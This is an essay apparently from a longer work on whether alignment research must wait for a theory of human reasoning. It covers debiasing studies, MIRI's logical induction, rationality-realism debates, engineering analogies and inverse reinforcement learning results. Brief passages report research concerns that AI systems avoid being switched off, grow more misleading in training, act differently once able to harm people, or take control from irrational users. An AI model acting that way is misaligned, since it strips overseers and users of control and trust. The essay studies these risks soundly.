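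Psychologists have such measures. In two experiments reported in 2015, Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single training session, either a video or a computer game with practice and feedback. The training covered six biases, including confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). Immediately afterwards, the games had reduced measured bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. These are large effects for one session, but the tests resembled the exercises.

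Forecasting is a harder test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training in probability and common errors. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. For example, a 70% forecast of something that happened scored 0.3² = 0.09. The training improved scores by 6% to 11%.

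The best evidence of transfer comes from Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019). They had 290 graduate students play the game against confirmation bias and solve a business case about whether to enter a car race, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the two were connected, and the course timetable determined which came first. Those who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, the one that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The timetable did not assign students truly at random, but the result is hard to explain as students giving the answer their trainers wanted.

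Studies like this are rare. Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found only 12 adequate studies that had checked whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks. Only one of these also checked whether the effects transferred to different tasks. None of the studies described here tested a CFAR workshop.

Training can therefore improve people's judgement somewhat, and may be worth an afternoon of a safety researcher's time, but that is far from a reason to delay technical work. In each study the experimenters knew, or later found out, which answers were better. Nobody has shown that an hour or a week of training helps people with questions that have no answer key, which is where defenders of the priority claim most need it to help. Yudkowsky gave his own blog posts a mixed verdict in the preface to their collected edition, *Rationality* (2015), where he said his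 biggest mistake was not realising that the hard part was practising the skills, not knowing the theory.

The psychology was also less solid than it looked. Soon after Yudkowsky finished the posts, researchers began repeating well-known experiments and found that many of the results did not hold up. Several famous findings about unconscious influences failed, though anchoring survived very well. A laboratory that had waited in 2009 for psychologists to complete their account of human error would have based some of its precautions on findings that later failed to replicate.

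Scientists rely on procedures that can produce sound results even when individual researchers are biased. They hide from the experimenter which patients took the drug, publish their predictions before collecting data, and reward rivals for finding mistakes. Procedures can also fail, as Shi and colleagues' precautions against deference did, but a team can measure the failure and try another procedure the next month.

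### What "deconfusion" was

Yudkowsky's institute, later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped for something more ambitious than training. Its researchers argued that people were too confused about reasoning, goals and decisions to say what a safe superhuman machine would be. They called the remedy deconfusion, meaning work on basic concepts until people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. They studied an idealised machine reasoner and had no particular interest in human psychology.

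In standard probability theory, a reasoner who is certain of some axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. The axioms of arithmetic determine every digit of pi, so this reasoner must give probability 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular, extremely distant digit is a 7. A real machine can't compute every digit and must act before it has finished reasoning, so it will be uncertain about some facts of logic. The standard theory has no rules for this logical uncertainty.

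In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for how a machine should assign degrees of belief to mathematical statements. They imagined a market in contracts, each of which pays $1 if a particular statement is true and nothing otherwise. The price of a contract is the machine's degree of belief in the statement, and the machine revises its prices daily as it proves more theorems. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The machine meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

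Much follows from that one condition. Suppose the machine values a statement at 60 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can sell it both contracts for $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1, because exactly one of the two is true. If the machine keeps making this mistake, the trader keeps collecting 10 cents, so in the long run its prices for a statement and its negation must add up to $1. Or suppose the machine pays 15 cents for each contract saying that a particular digit of pi, too distant to compute in time, is a 7. A trader who sells it a thousand of these, each for a different digit, collects $150 and pays out about $100, since roughly one digit in ten is a 7. The machine has to lower its price towards 10 cents, which is also the price a sensible person would give.

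The same condition applies to statements about the machine itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is well below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so traders buy it and collect $1. If the price is well above 50 cents, the sentence is false, and traders profit by selling it. Over a long series of such sentences, prices must approach 50 cents to prevent anyone from making a steady profit, whereas a reasoner that had to call each sentence true or false would contradict itself.

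Garrabrant's team also found an algorithm that meets the condition. This shows that a machine with limited time can have sensible beliefs about mathematics and about its own beliefs, which was far from obvious beforehand. However, the algorithm is much too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so its prices on any given day may be terrible. The result also covers only a machine's beliefs, not its goals.

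Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, came to think that their attempts to solve alignment had failed, and they knew of no new direction they wanted to pursue. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, and its researchers working on these foundations left to continue independently. The failure doesn't settle whether a theory is necessary, because a theory can be indispensable and still be too hard to find in the time available.

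If a theory of reasoning must come first and nobody is close to having one, the practical consequence is to stop building, and more philosophy in the meantime would not make it safe to continue. Yudkowsky has drawn roughly that conclusion. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that nobody wise would try to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like present methods and understanding. He also denies that MIRI ever hoped to get everything right by pure theory or to prove an AI safe, and says that mathematics cannot provide such a proof even in principle.

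### Whether reasoning has a crisp theory

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2018 that there was such a theory to find. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a few of its traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the attitude that reasoning resembles momentum "realism about rationality". People with this attitude tend to believe, for instance, that there is one ideal way to make decisions, or one correct degree of confidence for each body of evidence. Ngo thought reasoning was probably more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy.

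His doubt extends to human goals. We predict each other quite well by assuming that people have consistent beliefs and aims. Some alignment proposals go further and ask what a person would want if she were far more intelligent. Extending the assumption this far may be like using Newton's physics in place of Einstein's, which works except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their feel for thrown stones to reason about outer space. Ngo suspected that there is no single correct way to "scale up" a person, in which case the question may have no definite answer.

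Demski accepted most of this but denied that it mattered. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but biologists gained a great deal from the theory of evolution without having a formula for an animal's fitness. Anyone who noticed the similarities between species would want to explain them, and Demski felt the same about the similarities between intelligent agents.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that a rough theory is no use as a foundation for engineering. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about circuits because the addition almost always works, and a search engine is built on many such reliable layers. People can use a rough theory to draw conclusions one step away, such as that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but errors build up as they add further steps. Shah added that someone who wants to know how antidepressants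 work should test them on animals and doesn't need to study the theory of fitness.

Demski answered that security engineers manage without precise predictions of what attackers will do. They look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that these assumptions must hold for the system somebody actually builds. This seems right, and logical induction, the method Garrabrant's team developed, illustrates it. Its guarantees would reassure a developer only if she knew that her neural network behaved like the ideal market, and she has no way to establish this.

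Other replies were about whether a good reasoner must be complicated. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of agents, argued that a general theory can be simpler than any of the things it covers, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth. Another commenter gave the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps and fits in a few lines. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are far more so. A theory of what all good methods have in common could still be simple, but it would not tell a researcher how a particular one works.

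Another argument is based on flight. A complete explanation of how birds fly would be enormously complicated, yet engineers needed very little of it to build aeroplanes that are faster than any bird. People who want to build a reliable reasoner may likewise need some theory of reasoning but hardly any theory of *human* reasoning, which would weaken the claim that understanding human reasoning has to come first. The comparison is incomplete, however, because aeroplanes don't have to do what birds want, while an aligned AI system has to do what people want, and their wishes are part of the complexity that the engineers hoped to leave out.

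By 2020 Ngo's and Demski's views were closer than they had seemed. Ngo now distinguished knowing how a thing works from knowing what it is. People learned how voltage, current and resistance are related before anyone knew about electrons, and discovering electrons later helped them explain puzzling cases. He agreed that researchers would eventually want to know what intelligence is. He still objected to studying it by imagining it perfected, because "perfect fitness" is meaningless and "perfect rationality" might be too. Demski partly agreed, but he saw logical induction as an attempt to adapt an inherited ideal to reasoners with limited time. Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether to start with the ideal reasoner or with existing systems.

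### Rockets and steam engines

In October 2018 MIRI published a dialogue by Yudkowsky set in a world that has aeroplanes but not Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso thinks travellers will reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering as they go. Beth, who stands for MIRI, replies that nobody in their world knows how to aim at anything in space. Her institute is studying how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso finds this absurd, because nobody plans to travel by cannon.

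In Beth's problem, the ball stays up if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away. This requires v²/R = g, where v is the ball's speed, R the Earth's radius and g the acceleration due to gravity, so v = √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. The calculation leaves out everything that makes real rockets difficult, but a person who can't do it can't plot a course to the Moon. Beth also favours simple problems because, when a problem is precise, a colleague can show that a proposed solution fails. Someone with a huge diagram of gears and rudders can always say that his rocket won't have the fault a critic describes.

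This is a good defence of idealised mathematics, but the setting gives Beth an unfair advantage. Readers know that a short and powerful theory of motion exists, because they learned it at school. Ngo disputes whether reasoning has such a theory. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that the lesson depends on how much else is missing. People trying to reach the Moon in 1400 would have lacked the mathematics, the chemistry and the materials, and would first have had to invent systematic science. Readers of the dialogue also complained that it never explains why Alfonso's friends couldn't launch some rockets and learn from the results.

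Engineers built and sold useful steam engines for more than a century without knowing how much better an engine could be. Thomas Newcomen had one pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of a theory of heat engines until 1824. In its modern form, the theory says that an engine can turn at most 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of its cold and hot parts, measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 20°C and a boiler at 100°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines achieved around 1%.

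The builders of early steam engines had some scientific knowledge to work from. Newcomen's design relied on the seventeenth-century discovery that air has weight, and Watt made careful measurements of steam. Builders could also make mistakes and then correct them. When boilers burst and killed people, as they did throughout the nineteenth century, engineers examined the wreckage and built stronger ones.

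Yudkowsky concedes that people can achieve a lot by following recipes. Metallurgists made good alloys long before they knew about crystal structure, and he is willing to compare a modest AI engineer to them. He then imagines metallurgists who heat a city by piling up bricks of uranium and say they have observed no problems so far. Little happens while the pile is small, but a chain reaction starts once it exceeds a certain size.

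In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. They measured the neutrons in the pile as it grew and used the trend to predict closely how many layers would start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The team had never seen one, but they knew which quantity to measure in a small pile and how it would change in a larger one. They stopped the reaction with control rods after a few minutes. Their theory of neutrons was much more than a recipe, though less than a complete theory of reactors, and it included nothing about how physicists reason.

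Whether theory has to come before practice depends mainly on whether people can survive a failure and whether small trials are informative about large ones. Steam engineering met both conditions. Fermi's team could not risk a bad failure, but they could use neutron counts from a smaller pile to predict how a larger one would behave. Alignment researchers also want to use experiments on today's models to predict the behavior of much more capable ones, but so far they have no comparable measurement, and the more capable models may behave differently once they could succeed in harming people.

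Theory would not be enough either. NASA spent $813 million on the Mars Observer probe and lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky stresses that the engineers knew all the relevant physics. The best guess afterwards was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how hard it is to succeed with only one attempt, and it also shows that people can have a perfect fundamental theory and still not know how a crucial part will behave.

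The comments on *Irretrievability* get closest to the real disagreement. One commenter quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that people would learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Another replied that the issue is whether they will learn *enough* before the attempt that counts. A third pointed out that this depends on how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples do not show how much. The more encouraging stories about steam do not show this either.

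### Working on a problem before it appears

Adam Shimi has studied how alignment researchers could know anything about systems that do not exist yet. He compares them to doctors who must cure a disease before anyone has caught it. These doctors cannot test a theory on patients or try one drug after another. They can study similar diseases, but then they have to argue that those diseases are similar enough.

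Shimi finds useful kinds of argument in theoretical computer science. One comes from work on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. The algorithm is fast in practice, but on specially constructed problems it takes an enormous number of steps. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why it is usually fast by showing that the bad problems are so isolated that a small random change to one almost always produces an easy one. Shimi sees the same pattern in the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Goals without this tendency exist, but they are rare, so a slightly misstated goal will probably not be one of them. Putting the argument in this form makes its weak point easy to see, which is that developers do not pick goals at random and may be able to aim for the rare safe ones.

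A later essay, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022), lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing. "Epistemological vigilance" is a term from French philosophy and sociology for the habit of stating and questioning one's assumptions. A sociologist without this habit might ask children to sort their games into three categories he chose himself, then conclude that children's games fall into three categories.

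| Assumption | A case where it holds | Why it may fail for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: the demands on a design have known limits | A bridge builder can estimate the heaviest load | Nobody has a useful limit on what the system could work out or do |
| Direct access: people can experiment on the thing itself | Chemists can test a substance | The systems that cause most concern do not exist yet |
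| Iteration: people can safely try again | Apollo engineers tested parts until they stopped breaking | The first serious failure may be the last |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averages over present possibilities predict the future | Gas molecules in a box | A system that pursues a goal forcefully makes improbable outcomes probable |
| Closedness: people can study the thing in isolation | Many physics experiments | The system may exploit what the model left out, as hackers read secrets from a chip's power use |
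| Newtonian reaction: a push has a predictable effect | A billiard ball | The system may find another route, as some cancers do when a drug blocks one pathway |

Each of these assumptions fails in some other field. Geologists cannot rerun the past, and economists study people who react to their forecasts. Shimi holds that alignment is unusual because all six assumptions fail together, and the failures make each other worse. For example, if nobody can limit how bad a failure would be, nobody can safely try again.

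One item on the list, direct access, has improved since 2022, because researchers can now watch a model become more misleading during training, as Wen and colleagues did, instead of having to imagine it. Two others, closedness and boundedness, are partly up to the developers. Shimi allows them either to find a method that works without an assumption or to make the assumption true, for instance by restricting what a system can do. A team can begin either kind of technical work now.

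All six assumptions on the list are about AI systems and the world, but a researcher needs some self-awareness to notice that she has made them. She can get much of it from a written list and a colleague who disagrees with her. To find out whether her plan assumes iteration, for example, she can ask what she would do the day after it failed.

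## Inferring what people want when they make mistakes

A researcher's assumptions about people are harder to check than her assumptions about an AI system, which she can list and ask a colleague to criticize. If she wants a machine to learn what someone wants by watching what he does, she has to assume something about how his wants lead to his actions. There is a proof that she can't determine whether this assumption is right, however much of his behavior she observes. This proof is the best formal argument for the priority claim.

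Computer scientists call this kind of learning inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer assigns a number, called a reward, to each action in each situation, and the machine finds actions that produce high rewards. In the inverse problem, the machine is given the actions and has to find the rewards. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields assume people are rational apart from random disturbances, and that this assumption has often worked well. Economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences about cars and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Another team inferred people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps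 trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The assumption works less well for a student described in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019). She starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An AI system that assumes she is rational must infer that she wanted to lose sleep over a deadline she then missed. If it instead assumes she has a weakness for short-term pleasures, it might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and try to help by deleting her draft so she can write it again. Most people would say she misjudged how long the work would take.

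### Different wishes behind the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner. The reward R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner p contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. It turns the reward into a policy π, a complete list of what she does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer wants to know R but can learn at most π.

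Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 8 times in 10. Researchers commonly assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose the better option more often the better it is:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bd)).

Here d is how much more she wants tea than coffee, and b is how rational she is. If b is 0, she chooses at random. If b is large, she almost always takes the drink she prefers, and if b is negative, she tends to take the one she likes less. Developers use the same formula in RLHF, with b fixed at 1. If she chooses tea with probability 0.8, then e^(bd) must be 0.8/0.2 = 4, so bd = 1.386. If b = 1, her preference for tea is 1.386. If b = 2, it is only 0.693. If b = −1, it is −1.386, which means she prefers coffee but usually chooses tea.

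All three descriptions fit her choices exactly, and observing another ten thousand cups would only make the estimate of 1.386 more precise. But which drink she should get depends on which description is right. If tea costs her 1 unit more than coffee, it is worth the extra cost if d is 1.386 but not if d is 0.693. If b is −1, a waiter who cares about her should ignore her order and bring coffee.

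A model that assumes a person is noisily rational can fit her behaviour well even if she isn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability matches the noisily rational pursuit of some reward, which may not be the reward the person has.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They do this in one line, by choosing the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. They also single out three planner-reward pairs that fit anyone's behaviour.

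| Planner | Reward | The student who missed her deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted exactly this, including the lost sleep |
| Anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hated every step and took it for that reason |
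| Indifferent: produces the same behaviour for any reward | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing at all |

Hedging can't reduce an assistant's worst-case loss below a certain point when it doesn't know what a person wants. If a customer values one of tea and coffee at 1 and the other at −1, serving the wrong drink is a loss of 2. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 1, whichever drink she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, it loses at least half of the worst possible amount under some reward consistent with everything the person has done.

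### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The obvious response to the theorem is to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward. Scientists already choose among explanations this way when they draw a simple curve through a set of points, even though infinitely many others would fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any pair that reproduces the student's behaviour contains everything needed to compute that behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pairs in the table need only a few more lines than that minimum, so they are among the simplest explanations. For example, once a program can compute what the student does, "Give 1 point for whatever she does" adds very little to its length. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward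 also takes only a line or so. So whatever the sensible account of the student is, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people want has to state how much of each price was due to the digits, which can't be worked out from the prices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, and they concede that length depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. Counting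 a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

Shah and colleagues found in simulations that choosing a model by how well it predicts people's behavior can mean choosing the one that is worse at inferring what they want. They simulated people with various biases moving around a 14-by-14 grid with walls, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network had to learn both how these people planned and what the rewards were from 8,000 examples. When the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, it inferred rewards accurate enough to earn 86% of the available points on average. Without that initial training, it inferred rewards that earned 3%. Yet the network without the initial training was better at predicting what the simulated people would do after the walls moved. For those who planned perfectly, it predicted 72%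 of their moves correctly, compared with 64% for the other network.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines that researchers have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. They only have to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real researchers have far less to work with, and he thinks it is wide open. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are already in the table and people make mistakes about themselves too.

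Developers who only want a machine to do as well as an expert can have it copy her. But a perfect copy of the student will also miss the deadline. To do better than the student, the machine needs a model of her errors, which specifies which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Machine learning offers little help, because researchers usually treat a more accurate model as a better one, and a perfect copy is already accurate. Progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, though he thinks researchers are more likely to learn that their question was not well defined. If they did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, his best guess is that it would be something like reproductive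 success.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks on which people are roughly rational and a crude model of their errors is roughly right. The work with Google Maps may have succeeded because driving from one place to another is such a task, unlike designing a city or running a company.

To tell persuasion from trickery, a system needs some account of when people choose badly. Without one, it would conclude that people who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement like the product. But such an account is also dangerous, because once the system has concluded that a person chooses badly, it has a reason to stop her from choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann observe in an appendix that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. One reader of Christiano's essay proposed that in doubtful cases the default should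 be to protect people's ability to act for themselves, even if they end up with less of what they want. This default is also a normative assumption, and anyone can adopt it without a theory of how people think.

### How much a wrong model of the person matters

A model of human error can't be expected to be perfect, so developers need to know how accurate it must be. In the simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational hurt inferences about what they wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated walker could see only a few steps ahead, so it went to a small prize nearby instead of a larger one farther away. An observer who assumed the walker could see the whole map would conclude that it valued the two prizes about equally.

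Known irrationality can even help an observer infer preferences. A perfect chooser who prefers tea would take it ten times out of ten, and an observer would learn only that she prefers it. If she takes it eight times out of ten instead, an observer who knows how noisy her choices are can work out how strongly she prefers it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's choices improve, so that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, he can do almost as well as she does by copying her latest choice, but no method guarantees that he will learn how much better one film is than another. If he assumes instead that she learns what each film is worth to her but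 remains noisily rational, picking a film more often the more she likes it, he can infer the strength of her preferences from how often she picks each one.

Some wrong assumptions are almost harmless. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the inference method assumed a perfect planner and computed its plans exactly. It earned 98% of the points for simulated people who planned perfectly, and between 96% and 99% for people who were overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. For people whose only fault was random error, it earned 9%. When all the planners ran on the same kind of neural network, the learned ones, which made no such assumption, averaged 86 to 90%, compared with 80% for a fixed planner that assumed noisy rationality and 67% for one that assumed perfection. But the network planned only approximately, which lowered the score for people who planned perfectly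 from 98% to about 87%. The researchers concluded that the approximation lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains two sets of mathematical results that seem to contradict each other. The first shows that when actions can vary continuously, there is always a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model's but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Constructing this person requires giving her odd habits at exactly the points where the observer happened to look. The second set depends on an assumption that rules out such cases, which is roughly that valuing chocolate more never makes anyone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under this assumption, better models of people mean smaller errors in the inferred reward. The expected squared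 error is at most 2/c times the average gap between the model's behaviour and the person's, where c is larger the more sharply the evidence singles out one reward.

They tested this with ten people playing a computer game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The method had to infer the pad's location from how the players flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed they were expert pilots put the pad in the wrong place. The error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model, and they found no sign of a small flaw in the model causing a disastrous error. However, a landing pad is much easier to describe than what people want from a city, and the researchers knew where the pad was.

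Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee in one reward and 0.01 less in another, the two rewards are numerically very close but lead to different choices. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines the three most common models of human choice. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what actions lead to, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

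The reason is an older ambiguity that affects even perfectly rational people. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour determines a person's reward except for bonuses and penalties that cancel out over time. For example, a room might take away 9 points when someone enters and give her 10 when she leaves one step later. If she values the next step's points at 90% of the current step's, the room is worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so it doesn't affect what she does. An observer who assumes the 90% can't tell whether her reward includes this room, or one with a penalty and bonus a million times larger. But if she really values the next step at 91%, the ordinary room is worth 0.1 points and the larger one is worth 100,000. A machine that had wrongly included the larger room would give up everything she cares about to get her into it.

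Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the evidence best, which excludes this ambiguity. The two results are therefore compatible. The pessimistic result concerns rewards that an observer cannot rule out, but a method that favours modest rewards would be unlikely to infer that a room is worth millions. Which result is the better guide to practice depends on how much the developer already knows about what people could plausibly want. The developer has to get that knowledge from something other than the behaviour.

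Skalse and Abate say that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and artificial intelligence. They don't think anyone will ever have an error-free one. If they are right, their result is no reason to wait for such an account. Developers can already do what Skalse and Abate recommend, which is to test inferred rewards carefully, combine behaviour with other kinds of data, and build systems that act cautiously in case the reward is wrong.

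### Whether a normative assumption requires a theory

Worley moved from the need for normative assumptions to the question of whether moral facts exist. A defender of the priority claim might instead argue that we need a theory of human reasoning first, because inferring what people want requires assuming something about which of their actions are mistakes, and a mistake is a failure of reasoning.

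The last step doesn't follow, because the assumption can be very small. Suppose we offer the tea drinker a choice between £1 and £2, and assume that the extra pound is worth 1 unit to her. If she takes the £2 73% of the time, b is 1, and if she takes it 88% of the time, b is 2. If we also assume that she is as careful with drinks as with money, her preference for tea is worth £1.39 in the first case and 69p in the second, which rules out the possibility that she secretly prefers coffee. Neither assumption is a theory of reasoning. Shah and colleagues tried a version of this in which the network was first trained on tasks with known rewards, and it earned 90% of the points on average. They admit that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so the second assumption is the risky one.

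Even a complete description of how people reason would not be enough to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. If psychologists discovered exactly how an irrelevant number raises the price someone offers for chocolate, they would still have to decide whether the higher price was a mistake or the number had changed what that person wanted.

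A description of reasoning can help in other ways, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests that he may hold the only two cards that would beat it. She calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he will. She would call in either case, so her action doesn't reveal which she wants. Someone who could read her thoughts as a computer program might see which calculation she had made, if they knew what each part of the program represented. A theory of how brains represent such things might therefore settle questions that behaviour leaves open. This is the best case for studying human reasoning that the theorem provides, but it doesn't show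 that we need such a theory before we can begin.

### Ordinary assumptions and what language models learn from text

People routinely infer what others want. They understand that the student wanted to finish on time, and they mostly agree with one another about such cases. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to infer what people want.

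These assumptions work even though hardly anyone could state them, let alone derive them from a theory. An opponent of the priority claim can take this as proof that we can know what people want without first explaining how they think. The weakness of this argument is that people agree about easy cases but not always about harder ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule for rational decisions. When the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds about what was rational. A machine that had to learn from these participants which choices were errors would reach different conclusions depending on whom it asked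 and when.

Developers can use large language models to draw on people's shared assumptions without writing them down. The models' training text contains many remarks about regret, bad luck, weakness of will and good intentions. A developer could ask such a model whether the student wanted to miss her deadline, and would expect it to answer no. The theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour, and what people write about mistakes is evidence about mistakes only if we assume they are usually right about them, a modest assumption that most of us already make.

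It is less clear how far this goes. A model that has learned how people talk about missed deadlines has also learned their disagreements about gambles and the errors they all share. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that researchers have often found that language models think differently from people. By itself this is a weak objection, since a foreigner may reason unlike the locals and still know what they would regret. A better test would compare a model's judgements about which choices were mistakes with the judgements of the people who made those choices, once they have had time to reflect. Even a good result would not settle Christiano's harder cases. Nobody has much experience of judging which decisions about an entire city were mistakes, so the text a model learns from contains less shared judgement about them.

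### Whether machines should reason as people do

Keswani and colleagues argue in a position paper that, besides correctly inferring what people want, developers need methods for building AI systems that reason as their users would and report this reasoning truthfully. In one of their examples, a doctor must use an AI system to decide which dying patient gets a kidney. She might prefer a system that decides as she would to one that reaches similar decisions by a method foreign to her.

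Existing methods rarely check for this. Researchers often model moral choices as a weighted sum of factors, but many people interviewed used cut-off rules. Suppose a doctor never gives a kidney to a patient with less than a year to live. A weighted sum may match nearly all her past decisions and still recommend such a patient because he is young and has waited a long time. This is another case of a misspecified model, and one that a user might notice.

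Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans and told them to assume that all the systems were equally accurate. About 87% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer a system that reasoned as people do. A clear majority preferred one in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. Weather forecasting was among the areas where they were least likely to care. The wording may have encouraged these preferences, since the survey described human-like reasoning as that of "a thoughtful, informed person" and the alternative as possibly "unfamiliar or foreign". The survey measured what people would like to use, not whether such systems would be safer, and Keswani and colleagues argue mainly from trust and adoption. They want their methods to complement existing ones, so they are not claiming that alignment must wait until human reasoning is understood.

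Some critics hold that neural networks already work like brains, but Keswani and colleagues reply that even the best networks operate at a different level of abstraction from human reasoning. Others expect human-like systems to be less accurate, or to need too much data about each user. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why accuracy must suffer, and they suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. The most serious objection is that trust should rest on performance, whatever the process. This is convincing for weather forecasts, because anyone can compare the forecast with the weather. But there is no agreed list of correct decisions about kidneys, so the doctor has little except the reasoning to go by.

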